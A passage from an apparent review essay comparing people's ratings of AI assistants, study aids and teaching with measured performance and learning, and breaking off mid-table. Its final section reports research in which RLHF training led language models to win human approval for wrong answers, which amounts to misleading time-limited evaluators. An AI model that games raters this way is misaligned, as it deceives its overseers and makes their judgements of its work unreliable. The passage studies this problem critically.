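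People might also judge better after using the AI, since many of Planorama's flaws appeared only in use, but the evidence is mixed. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants rated their own success at a task that the researchers scored by a final count of discs. The ratings correlated with the real scores at 0.41, so people had some idea of how they had done. But they could also be wrong as a group. In a later round without AI, participants who had worked with one earlier rated their success higher than those who had never had one, although they did not do reliably better.

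In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) found that using a model may teach people little about its quality. They gave each of 162 participants one of six models to use for three tasks. Participants described a target image so that a program could recreate it, drafted a message to an employer and invented funny acronyms. Each participant first saw a page that described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker model. The description did not affect the quality of the finished work, which rose with the model's real capability. But participants who read the flattering description still rated the model higher at the end, though the difference was smaller than at the start.

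How well participants had done did not predict how their opinion of the model changed, but whether the model had met their expectations and how much more confident they felt about the tasks did. GPT-5 graded all the work against a rubric. Participants gave their final ratings at the end of the session, apparently without seeing these grades, so the result concerns impressions formed through use alone. Planorama users, by contrast, found out whether their answer was right, but they were not asked to rate the plan again afterwards, so it is unclear how much that knowledge would have improved their judgement.

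Balepur and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied two subjects where a program can check the answer, and did not measure usefulness for tasks such as writing. Their user study cost $4,000, far more per label than ordinary comparisons, and they suggest reserving such measurement for selected cases or asking experts, such as teachers, to judge which answers help. They call for tests in more domains, but note that earlier experiments with coding assistants and vocabulary mnemonics also found differences between preference and usefulness.

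They propose starting from what helps and then adapting it to the user's taste. They warn that training on task success alone risks a paternalistic "eat your veggies" effect, in which the assistant gives people what is good for them whether they like it or not. But their measure of what helps is narrow. It rewards a correct first answer and a short time, so Planorama would label a plan less useful if it took longer but taught the user the method. A student preparing for an exam could reasonably prefer that plan. In the experiment with the disc-scored task, the people who did best with AI help tended to do worse without it, with a correlation of −0.31.

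## Coding assistants: what programmers like and how fast they finish

When an AI assistant suggests a few lines of code, programmers accept them or keep typing, and the company behind the assistant can easily record the choice. Finding out whether the assistant makes them faster is harder, because it takes an experiment with a group that works without one. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment, which tested whether data on how often programmers accept suggestions could stand in for measuring their speed. Newer models have since replaced the 2023 and 2024 models used in the study, so the results are now more useful for judging these measures than for judging the assistants.

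### Seven models in one code editor

The 243 participants, 80% of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to solve as many Python tasks as possible in a web-based editor. Some had autocomplete, which suggested code whenever they stopped typing for two seconds or pressed a shortcut key. Others had a chat window, and a control group of 39 had no model. The autocomplete models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's open model CodeLlama, 7b and 34b. The chat models were chat versions of those three, plus GPT-4o. Each participant outside the control group used only one of the seven models.

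The 17 tasks included short algorithmic puzzles, table manipulation, and completing or changing existing code. Each participant worked through one of five sets of these tasks. The models could not see the task description, so participants had to explain what they wanted, as they would at work. A task counted as complete once the code passed hidden tests.

The researchers measured success by time per task and number of tasks completed. They measured preference by the share of autocomplete suggestions participants accepted, the share of chat messages participants copied code from, and a helpfulness score out of ten at the end.

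### A faster model that programmers liked less

Participants without a model averaged 400 seconds per task. The table compares the three models that had both an autocomplete and a chat version. Its times pool the two versions.

| Measure | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task compared with no model | +10 s | −64 s | −78 s |
| Autocomplete suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
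| Chat messages with code copied | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Helpfulness (out of 10) | 4.19 | 3.3 | 5.09 |
| Own success, autocomplete users (out of 20) | 6.50 | 7.96 | 9.11 |
| Own success, chat users (out of 20) | 7.43 | 8.00 | 9.28 |

Participants saved nearly as much time with CodeLlama-34b as with GPT-3.5, but they accepted CodeLlama-34b's suggestions and copied from its chat replies least often, and rated it least helpful. CodeLlama-7b did better on all three measures of preference, although its users took slightly longer than people with no model.

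The last two rows come from a workload questionnaire, in which participants rated how successful they had been. The three models rank in the same order on these ratings as on task times, for both autocomplete and chat. The control group's average of 7.56 falls between the averages for the two CodeLlama models, as its task times do. People with CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete reported more frustration than any other group. Participants seem to have known roughly how well they had done without crediting the assistant. But the groups were small and the paper reports no tests of these differences, so the matching order could be due to chance.

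### What the acceptance rate leaves out

Participants' comments suggest two reasons for CodeLlama-34b's unpopularity. When the researchers asked autocomplete users what needed improving, 54% of the answers about CodeLlama-34b mentioned missing context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. Its suggestions were often unrelated to the existing code or in the wrong programming language. One rejected suggestion repeated imports already in the program, and another ended in Korean. In chat, six participants complained about CodeLlama-34b's slow replies, compared with two and one for the other models. It took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others.

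Neither fault need cost much time. A programmer can dismiss a suggestion in the wrong language at a glance, and the researchers found no significant effect of the slower replies on performance. To see how a model with a low acceptance rate can still save more time, write a for the acceptance rate, v for the average time an accepted suggestion saves after the programmer has checked and repaired it, and c for the time it takes to read a suggestion. Then

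time saved per suggestion = a · v − c

The acceptance rate doesn't measure how much time an accepted suggestion saves. Suppose each one saves 60 seconds with the larger CodeLlama and 20 seconds with the smaller one. Out of 100 suggestions from each model, programmers accept five from the larger and save 300 seconds, or accept nine from the smaller and save 180, before subtracting the same reading time from both. These savings are invented, but the larger model would save more time overall as long as each accepted suggestion saved more than 1.8 times as much as one from the smaller model.

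Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code, word for word, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. This survival measure gives some information about v. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which agrees with the task times. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it with the editor's formatting and then delete it, and the acceptance rate counts this as approval. The survival measure excludes those cases and reflects the programmer's judgement after reading the code in place, and perhaps after running it.

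The survival measure counts a good suggestion as gone if the programmer changes even one character. It also covers only accepted suggestions, so CodeLlama-34b's survival rate would have to be more than 1.8 times CodeLlama-7b's for it to leave more code in place per suggestion shown. The measure agreed with task times across three models in an exploratory analysis, so it should be tested on more models before anyone relies on it.

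The acceptance rate also depends on timing. Participants were three to ten times as likely to accept a suggestion when they had asked for it, and some complained that unrequested suggestions broke their train of thought. When they asked, they seemed to accept CodeLlama-34b's suggestions more often than CodeLlama-7b's, which reverses the overall order and is consistent with the task times. Unrequested suggestions may therefore explain some of the larger model's low overall acceptance rate.

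The acceptance rate may simply be a good measure of programmers' opinions. *AIDev* (2026) cites research by Ziegler and colleagues, who linked editor records with surveys and found that the acceptance rate was a better predictor of how productive programmers felt than coarse measures of output. In RealHumanEval, acceptance rates and helpfulness scores also produced the same ranking.

### How firm the reversal is

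Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance. Among the three models in the table, only one pair supports this. Programmers preferred GPT-3.5 to both CodeLlama models and finished tasks faster with it, but the CodeLlama model they preferred was the slower of the two. Preferences therefore match task times in two of the three pairs. That is a higher rate than in the study of plans, though three pairs are far too few for the figure to mean much.

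The reversal is also uncertain. The difference between the 5% and 9% acceptance rates has a p-value of 0.19, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The difference in copied chat code was not significant either. Compared with no model, only GPT-3.5's time saving was significant (p = 0.04), while CodeLlama-34b's had a p-value of 0.12. If that value is unadjusted, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 145 seconds saved to 17 seconds lost. The researchers had hoped for 50 people per group but got about 30, so they pooled the autocomplete and chat versions of each model. The 64-second saving therefore includes chat users, while the 5% acceptance rate covers only autocomplete users.

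Comparing only the chat models avoids that mixture. People using the chat version of CodeLlama-34b finished tasks 22.8% faster than people using the chat version of CodeLlama-7b (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%), but the two groups copied code from the replies about equally often. The data therefore give more support to the claim that the preference measures failed to detect a real improvement than to the claim that programmers preferred the worse model. Participants also rated chat as clearly more helpful than autocomplete (p < 0.001), although people performed about equally well with either version of a model.

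No model significantly increased the number of tasks that people completed, but the sessions may have been too short for an increase to appear, as the researchers also suspect. Participants finished 3.6 tasks on average, so saving 78 seconds on each would free less than five minutes, which is not enough for another task at the control group's pace.

GPT-4o needs separate treatment because the researchers added it after its release instead of assigning people to it alongside the other groups, so its users may have differed from earlier participants. GPT-4o users saved 60 seconds per task (p = 0.10) and gave the highest helpfulness score, 6.9. However, the model was available only as chat, which people rated higher anyway.

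Acceptance could be a useful training signal even if it clearly misranked models. RLHF compares answers to the same prompt, whereas here different people judged different models. Within each model, acceptance could still separate good suggestions from bad ones. For example, the programmer who rejects a suggestion in Korean is surely right. Mozannar and colleagues propose training models on accepted and rejected suggestions, and on which accepted code lasts.

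### Benchmark scores and working speed

The researchers also compared task times with scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems with automatic tests. Programmers generally worked faster with higher-scoring models, but the gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score. CodeLlama-34b's chat version scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b's, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, with an interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. Chat users of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly in speed.

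This resembles *ChatBench*, where GPT-4o's large lead over a smaller model shrank once people used both. The test is also fairly easy for a benchmark to pass, because the researchers chose models with clearly different scores.

Task type may explain some of the disproportion. With a model, participants spent 26.3% less time on data manipulation and 17.1% less on editing existing code, but 11.4% more on algorithmic puzzles. HumanEval consists of such puzzles, and the researchers took most of their puzzles from it. A model could therefore gain many points on HumanEval by solving the kind of problem where it doesn't save people time. Participants sent the chat models the most messages about data manipulation, so they used the assistant most on the tasks where it saved the most time, even if they did not rate the most helpful model highest.

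### Estimated and measured speed in METR's 2025 trial

Students solving short tasks in an unfamiliar editor tell us little about professionals working on software they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial of such professionals by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers listed 246 bug fixes, new features and other tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

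Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

METR's confidence interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, so the effect could be close to zero. But even with a 2% slowdown, the developers' estimate would have been 22 percentage points too favourable, so the evidence that they misjudged their speed is stronger than the evidence that they slowed down.

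The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without, so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, which was harder to judge because they never did the same task both with and without it. Participants in RealHumanEval could rate their own success more easily because the editor showed them whether their code had passed.

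The measured times also came from the developers, who reported how long they had spent on each task, but the researchers could check those reports against screen recordings. They had no comparable record for checking the estimated saving.

An estimate of time saved is a claim about a quantity with a true value, whereas a preference rating can reflect how pleasant or easy an assistant is to use. A developer could therefore know that an assistant slows her down and still rate it highly. The estimate also compares a whole set of tools with no AI, rather than one answer with another. In both cases, however, the user judges the value of help without seeing what would have happened otherwise, and the same impressions, such as a quick first draft or less typing, could raise both. The trial does not show whether these developers would have given a higher rating to the more useful of two assistants.

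Ease may partly explain why developers liked the tools. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues list "trading speed for ease" among the factors whose role in the slowdown is unclear. A developer who knowingly made that trade would resemble the student who prefers a finished solution to a hint. But these developers also thought AI had made them faster, so at least some of the gap between their preference and their performance came from misjudging their speed. They believed this even though they accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

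Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that the slowdown occurs in other settings. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. A programmer starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code might well have saved time, even with the models of early 2025.

### The 2026 follow-up

In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025. In it, 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. These included coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out several steps of a task on their own. METR recruited the new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, and paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

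The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because the developers' preferences interfered with the measurement. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One developer from the first trial was torn about returning because "I really like using AI!" Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without it.

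METR expects these choices to hide some of the benefit, since developers would mostly hold back tasks on which they thought AI would help a lot. If the developers were right, the experiment lost the tasks with the largest gains. The first trial gives a reason to doubt their predictions, although the tools have improved since. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what participants said in conversation, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

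Time had also become harder to record because developers worked on other things while an agent ran. METR is considering running shorter experiments with better pay, using fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks but would probably make more of them refuse to join. The update does not compare estimated and measured speed again, so the 39-percentage-point gap between them describes the tools of early 2025.

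### Opinions and output since then

Most of the newer evidence covers opinions or output but not both. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers about their own gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but isn't important to the project. The dashboard would count as a success if judged by time per task, so even an accurate measure of speed is an imperfect measure of what people achieve.

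Participants thought highly of the tools. The median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access to AI for a month, though METR treats this answer as weak evidence. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, possibly because the first trial had made them cautious or because they do different work.

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of coding assistants and productivity. Of 90 results based on developers' perceptions, 71.1% were positive and 6.7% negative. Of 77 results based on objective measures, 54.5% were positive and 14.3% negative. As in METR's first trial, perceptions were more favorable than measurements. But the comparison is between different studies with different tasks, and many results come from the same papers, so the reviewers call their test exploratory. Some surveys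 also don't separate no effect from a negative effect, since a developer who disagrees that AI improved her productivity may mean that it changed nothing or that it made things worse.

In the same review, however, five of the eight results on how developers assessed the tool itself were negative, mostly because of inaccurate output. Developers could report faster work and still criticise the assistant, much as people did with CodeLlama-34b. Conversely, 86% of the 2,898 engineers in *Beyond the Commit* (2026) were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, although about 60% reported saving less than an hour. Both figures are self-reports, so they show only that engineers can be satisfied with a tool without believing it saves them much time.

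*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, who were asked to rate each piece of work out of five stars. Users rated only about 5% of interactions, so the researchers trained a model to predict the missing ratings. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of seven kinds of task.

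Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of the limits of benchmarks, but it could equally be a sign of the limits of ratings, which did not measure what users achieved. In RealHumanEval, ranking the two CodeLlama models by benchmark score gave the same order as ranking them by task time, but ranking them by user rating did not.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines how using Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent at Microsoft affected the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Becker and colleagues point out that this number can rise just because developers split the same work into smaller pull requests.

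As of October 2026, no study of coding agents seems to have recorded both users' ratings and a measured result of the same work. The OpenHands platform may be a practical place to collect both. Chen and colleagues already use an agent's submission of code to a project as a clue to whether the user was satisfied. If they also checked whether that code was still there a month later, they could compare users' star ratings with code survival over a much longer period than the 60 seconds Mozannar and colleagues tried.

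## Vocabulary study aids: ratings and recall

A flashcard app can record a student's rating of a memory aid and, a few cards later, test whether she has learned the word. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), which shares a lead author with the Planorama study, used such an app to compare students' ratings of an aid with how quickly they learned from it. The researchers then trained a language model on both kinds of data.

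The aids are keyword mnemonics, which link a hard word to a simpler one that sounds similar. For example, "benevolent" sounds like "benefit", and a boss who gives employees benefits is kind. To write aids for the vocabulary of the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2 70B, an open model from 2023, on 889 well-rated mnemonics from a public website. The model then wrote two different aids for each new word. Over three months, 45 students gave 2,684 "preferences" on 472 pairs of aids. This count includes learning results as well as opinions.

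### One card, three signals

A student sees the word "obtuse" and types a definition. If she gets it wrong, the app shows her one of two study aids and puts the card back in the pile. She also rates the aid out of five. One aid, which got a 1, linked "obtuse" to "abuse" on the grounds that a victim of abuse may not understand the situation, just as an obtuse person is slow to understand.

The app later shows the card again and counts how many turns the student needs to get it right. The student who studied with the "abuse" aid needed one turn, the best possible result.

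Once a student answers a card correctly, the app shows her both aids and asks which would help her learn better, or whether they are equal. Nobody chose the "abuse" aid.

For each pair, the researchers could then compare which aid got more votes, which had the higher average rating and which had students who needed fewer turns on average.

The three signals come from somewhat different groups of students. Students rated an aid only after getting the word wrong, and before they knew whether the aid would work. They chose between aids only after getting the word right, so some of them had known it from the start. The study has 1,693 choices but 602 learning results, which suggests that many choices came from students who didn't need an aid. Students who already know a word may find it hard to judge what would help someone who doesn't.

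### Agreement between opinions and learning

The researchers left out ties and any signal with fewer than three responses for a pair. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the percentages and sample sizes, assuming that the pairs are independent.

| Signals compared | Pairs | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and ratings | 80 | 67.5% | 57% to 77% |
| Ratings and learning | 73 | 50.7% | 39% to 62% |
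| Choices and learning | 59 | 40.7% | 29% to 53% |

The two kinds of opinion agreed with each other more often than chance, but neither reliably matched learning. Students chose the more effective aid in 24 of 59 pairs (40.7%). This is not significantly different from 50%, so it does not show that they tended to choose the worse aid. Random choices would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

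The researchers also compared each student's rating of an aid with the number of turns that student then needed. The correlation was −0.06, with a 95% interval of about −0.16 to 0.04 if it was calculated from the 389 ratings reported in the study. If students could tell which aids would help them, high ratings would go with few turns and the correlation would be clearly negative.

A strong correlation was never possible, though, because luck strongly affects a single student's turns. Suppose half the aids give a 75% chance of getting the word right on each turn and the other half give 55%. A student who always rated the first kind higher would produce a correlation of only −0.24. The data are inconsistent with judgement that good, but students with half that skill could easily have produced them.

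### How far to trust the learning label

The learning label is probably much noisier than the one in Planorama, which used about seven runs per plan. Each pair of study aids had 3.5 learning results on average, or fewer than two students per aid. The app also graded typed definitions by their word overlap with the correct definition, and students could override its grade.

Suppose one aid gives a 70% chance of success per turn, another gives 60%, and two students study with each aid. The better aid wins only 63% of the pairs that don't tie. By the formula used for Planorama's label noise, an observed 40.7% would mean that students picked the worse aid 86% of the time. That is hard to believe, so bad luck is more likely. The interval for ratings would be consistent with students picking the better aid anywhere from 9% to 96% of the time.

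An appendix offers some evidence that the labels reflect a real difference, but the gap it reports is about what chance alone would produce. Students averaged 1.24 turns with the winning aids and 2.13 with the losing ones. As with Planorama's plans, sorting by results creates a gap even between identical aids. If every aid gave a 65% chance of success per turn, and two students studied with each, the "winners" would average 1.20 turns and the "losers" 2.11.

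The study shows that opinions are a poor substitute for its learning label, though this may be partly because the label is flawed. We can't conclude from these data that students prefer aids that teach them less. If the aids hardly differed in effect, students would also have lost little learning by choosing the wrong one.

These results cover only short-term recall. A card left the pile after one correct answer, so the study did not measure whether the student still knew the word a week later, when an exam candidate would need it. An odd image might help for five minutes but be forgotten sooner than a duller link.

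### Training on opinions and results together

The researchers did not want to discard either kind of signal, so they built a Bayesian model that estimates one hidden number for each aid, its effectiveness θ, between 0 and 1. The model treats all three signals as noisy consequences of θ. For choices it uses a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows ties:

P(a student chooses A over B) = a / (a + b + τ), where a = σ(α₁θ_A + β₁) and b = σ(α₁θ_B + β₁)

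The quantity τ sets how often students declare a tie. For learning, θ determines the chance p of getting the word right on each turn:

P(a student needs t turns) = p · (1 − p)^(t−1), where p = σ(α₂θ + β₂)

If p is 0.7, for example, 70% of students need one turn, 21% need two and 6% need three. A third formula links θ to the spread of ratings from 1 to 5. The model estimates every θ together with the slopes α and offsets β, and the aid with the higher θ wins the pair. An aid that ties on votes can therefore win if its students learned the word faster.

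The slopes, which are estimated from the data, determine how much each signal counts. The model does not require a higher θ to mean faster learning. Choices made up 63% of the data, and θ mostly followed them. The researchers report that the combined label and the majority's choice nearly always agreed on their main dataset. To get enough disagreement for one experiment, they had to add pairs with only two votes and use a sample of the model's estimates. When they held back a fifth of the data, the model's fit was significantly worse on the unseen learning results but not on the unseen choices or ratings.

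They then trained the mnemonic writer with DPO, using the combined label to decide which aid in each pair should become more likely. GPT-4 compared the two models' aids for 500 new words in both orders, and a win counted only if it picked the same aid both times. The DPO model beat the model that had only been fine-tuned on 29% of words, lost on 18%, and tied on the rest.

To see whether combining signals had helped, the researchers also trained a model on choices alone. When both models learned from the same pairs, neither was better: the combined label won 19% of the time and choices won 21%. The full model did better than the choices-only model, winning 28% to 18%, but it also had 37% more training pairs. Choices alone could label 348 pairs, and the combined label added 117 that were tied on votes and 12 without a usable vote. Some of the gain may come from these extra examples. A model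 trained with the ties broken at random would have shown how much the ratings and learning results contributed.

None of this shows that students learn faster with the final model's aids, because no student studied with them. GPT-4's judgement is another opinion about quality. The researchers used it because human judgements are expensive, and they checked it against people's preferences. GPT-4 agreed with website users on 80% of 200 test pairs, but those pairs had especially large differences in votes. On the app's own pairs, it chose the students' favourite 51% of the time and the other aid 26% of the time, and called the rest ties.

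Two memory researchers also rated aids that the trained model, GPT-4 and a professional writer had each produced for 50 words. They gave the two models similar scores for clarity and for how strongly the keyword was linked to the meaning. For how easy the aids were to picture, the trained model scored 1.91 out of five, GPT-4 scored 2.52 and the writer scored 3.38. These ratings were also judgements of quality rather than measurements of learning. A trial that randomly gave new students aids from the models trained with and without learning results, and tested the students a week later, would show whether training on those results helps students learn.

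### Why the researchers kept the opinions

The researchers argue against training on learning alone mainly by pointing to the "abuse" card. Measured by learning, it was an excellent aid, and earlier research had found that bizarre mnemonics can help students remember. But a reviewer noted that it might hurt people who had experienced abuse and make them feel that the aid was calling them slow. The low rating and lack of votes reflected this problem, which the turn count could not measure.

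*A SMART Mnemonic* treats being liked and being effective as equally valuable goals for a study aid. Students are unlikely to keep using an app if they dislike its aids, even if the aids work well. Considering students' preferences also gives them some say over how the app teaches them, which partly answers the worry about paternalism in the Planorama study.

However, a single score is a strange way to prevent offence, because it lets quick learning compensate for an insulting aid. With fewer than two learning results per aid on average, one lucky result could also have a large influence on the score. Removing every aid that somebody flags and then ranking the rest by results would be more direct. The researchers did something similar when they removed 111 offensive or culturally narrow mnemonics from the first training set by hand.

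They also warn that training a news model on clicks could spread misinformation, and that training advertisements on viewing time could make them addictive. These are good reasons to be careful about learning from behaviour. But someone can click on an article and gain nothing from it, whereas a student who recalls a correct definition has learned at least part of what they came for.

### What students feel they have learned

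Education researchers have tested students' sense of their own learning with much larger samples. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty et al., 2019) compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. In one, students tried problems in small groups before the instructor gave the solution. In the other, they listened to a fluent lecture with the same handouts and solutions. The researchers randomly divided the 149 students into two groups, and each group studied one topic by each method.

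After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test. After the group work, they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test, enough to move an average student to about the 68th percentile, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Unlike the mnemonic study, this study is good evidence that students can give lower ratings to the method that teaches them more.

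Deslauriers and colleagues think students take the effort of active learning as a sign that they aren't learning, and assume they understand the material when a lecturer explains it smoothly. In follow-up interviews described by The Hechinger Report, students called the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their errors. An AI tutor trained on such ratings would learn to lecture. The student in the earlier example who prefers a finished solution to a hint may know that she will learn less from it, but many of these students seem to have thought the lecture taught them more.

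Other studies don't always find this reversal. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* supports it, reporting that 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised crossover trial, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that medical students, who already have a degree, may be better at judging their own learning. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) found higher knowledge and confidence after an active workshop but no better evaluations. With only 39 students, the study could have missed a modest difference.

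Universities face the same problem when they use course ratings to judge teachers. The best evidence comes from courses in which different instructors teach sections of the same material and all students take the same exam, so researchers can check whether higher-rated sections also have higher average exam scores. In an influential 1981 review, Cohen estimated the correlation at 0.43. By the conversion given earlier, the higher-rated of two sections would do better on the exam about 64% of the time.

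Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, challenged this figure with 97 such studies. Most had ten or fewer sections, and small studies can produce very high correlations by chance. If journals prefer striking results, the published average will be too high. The unadjusted average correlation was 0.23, which corresponds to 57% agreement. Uttl and colleagues then restricted the analysis to studies that accounted for students' prior ability, and they corrected for the excess of strong results in small studies. The estimate fell to −0.06 (interval −0.17 to 0.07).

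They conclude that ratings and learning are unrelated. That is slightly too strong, because the same correction applied to all 97 studies leaves a correlation of 0.12, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.21. The studies that control for ability still give the better estimate, because able students can raise a section's exam results without help from the teacher. A university that promoted its best-rated teachers would improve student learning little, if at all.

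The near-zero correlation for course ratings is consistent with the reversal in the Harvard experiment. The two kinds of class in that experiment differed mainly in how much effort they demanded, and more effort raised test scores but lowered ratings. Ordinary instructors also differ in clarity, friendliness and other ways, some of which may raise both scores and ratings. The relationship between the two depends on how the classes being compared differ, just as the covariance between reward and task value depends on which options are compared.

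### AI tutors tested on learning

Recent trials have directly measured what students learn from AI tutors, but few of their opinion measures can show whether students prefer the tutors that teach them most. The largest trial, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), gave 2,383 students either an hour of GRE tutoring, from one of 13 AI tutors or a human tutor, or unrelated videos. Students with an AI tutor gained about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos. Students with a human tutor gained 0.6 points more than those with an AI tutor, with a 90% interval from 2.2 points in favour of humans to 1.0 in favour of AI.

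In this study, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons of lesson plans and practice problems written by the AI models. They clearly favoured Anthropic's models, especially Opus. But the AI tutor with the highest average learning gain was different for each of the seven parts of the exam, and among the strongest quarter of maths students, four of the five highest gains came with Google's Gemini models. Northcutt and colleagues call that last finding exploratory, and a lesson plan is only part of an hour's tutoring. Still, Balepur and colleagues proposed asking experts such as teachers as a cheaper way to find out what helps, and these results don't clearly show that expert preferences would identify the tutor from which students learn most.

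*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found better learning but no increase in students' ratings of the course or instructor. The estimated effect on satisfaction was −0.11 standard deviations (95% interval −0.31 to 0.10). The ratings came from ordinary end-of-term evaluations, in which students may have had no reason to credit the AI. A university that relied on these evaluations would still have had no sign that the tool worked.

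*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in which opinions did match results. When 165 pupils at five British secondary schools got a maths question wrong, they received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person working alone or LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, with a person checking every message. Pupils then answered the first question on the next topic correctly 56.2% of the time after hints, 60.7% after a human tutor and 66.2% after LearnLM. The interval for LearnLM's lead over the human tutors ran from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points.

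Pupils rated the helpfulness of tutoring at 3.9 out of five and of hints at 3.6. But only 27 pupils answered the survey, and the intervals overlap almost completely. The reported ratings also combine LearnLM with the human tutors, so they don't show whether pupils preferred the kind of tutoring that seemed to teach them more.

The human supervisors' corrections show the tension between teaching and pleasing pupils more clearly. Supervisors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, and 44% of those changes adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating pupils. LearnLM tended to keep asking why an answer was right after the pupil had found it and wanted to leave. Supervisors often stepped in because frustrated pupils lost interest in the question, so a question that is good teaching in principle may teach nothing to a pupil who has stopped trying. No group in the trial received LearnLM's messages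 unedited, so it is unknown how many of the cut questions would have been worth the annoyance.

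## Question answering: training that raised approval of wrong answers

The studies of plans, coding assistants and study aids mostly compared people's opinions with results at a single point in time. They don't show what happens when a developer trains a model to get good ratings. If some wrong answers fool raters, training could make those answers more common, and ratings would become less reliable as they rise.

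In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. Training raised approval but hardly changed accuracy, and people accepted more wrong answers. A critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026), found faults in the training that undermine much of the result.

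### Judging answers against the clock

One of the two tasks used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and argued for it. The other task used APPS, a benchmark of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

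Thirty-five evaluators judged the answers about passages. They could see the passage and the model's argument but had only three minutes per question. Reading a passage of 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) takes about 15 minutes, so an evaluator had time for about a fifth of it. The recorded correct answers came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code and write their own tests.

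Evaluators earned $3 instead of $1.50 for a correct verdict on a passage question, and up to $9 for one on a program, so they were trying to judge whether an answer was right, a narrower task than saying which answer they liked. The researchers had also dropped ten of the 45 people they hired for the passages and ten of the 20 for the programs, for faults such as agreeing with whatever the model argued. The casual visitors whose votes many developers use would probably have done worse.

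The researchers used three training rewards. Two were reward models for the passage questions, one trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages. For programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. A pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation among the evaluators' own verdicts. The correlation between correctness and the verdicts was only 0.49.

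### Approval and error before and after training

An answer counted as approved if the evaluator gave it more than a 50% chance of being correct, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. The arrows in the table point from the value before training to the value after. The approximate accuracy figures come from Chandna and colleagues.

| Measure | Passages, general reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programming |
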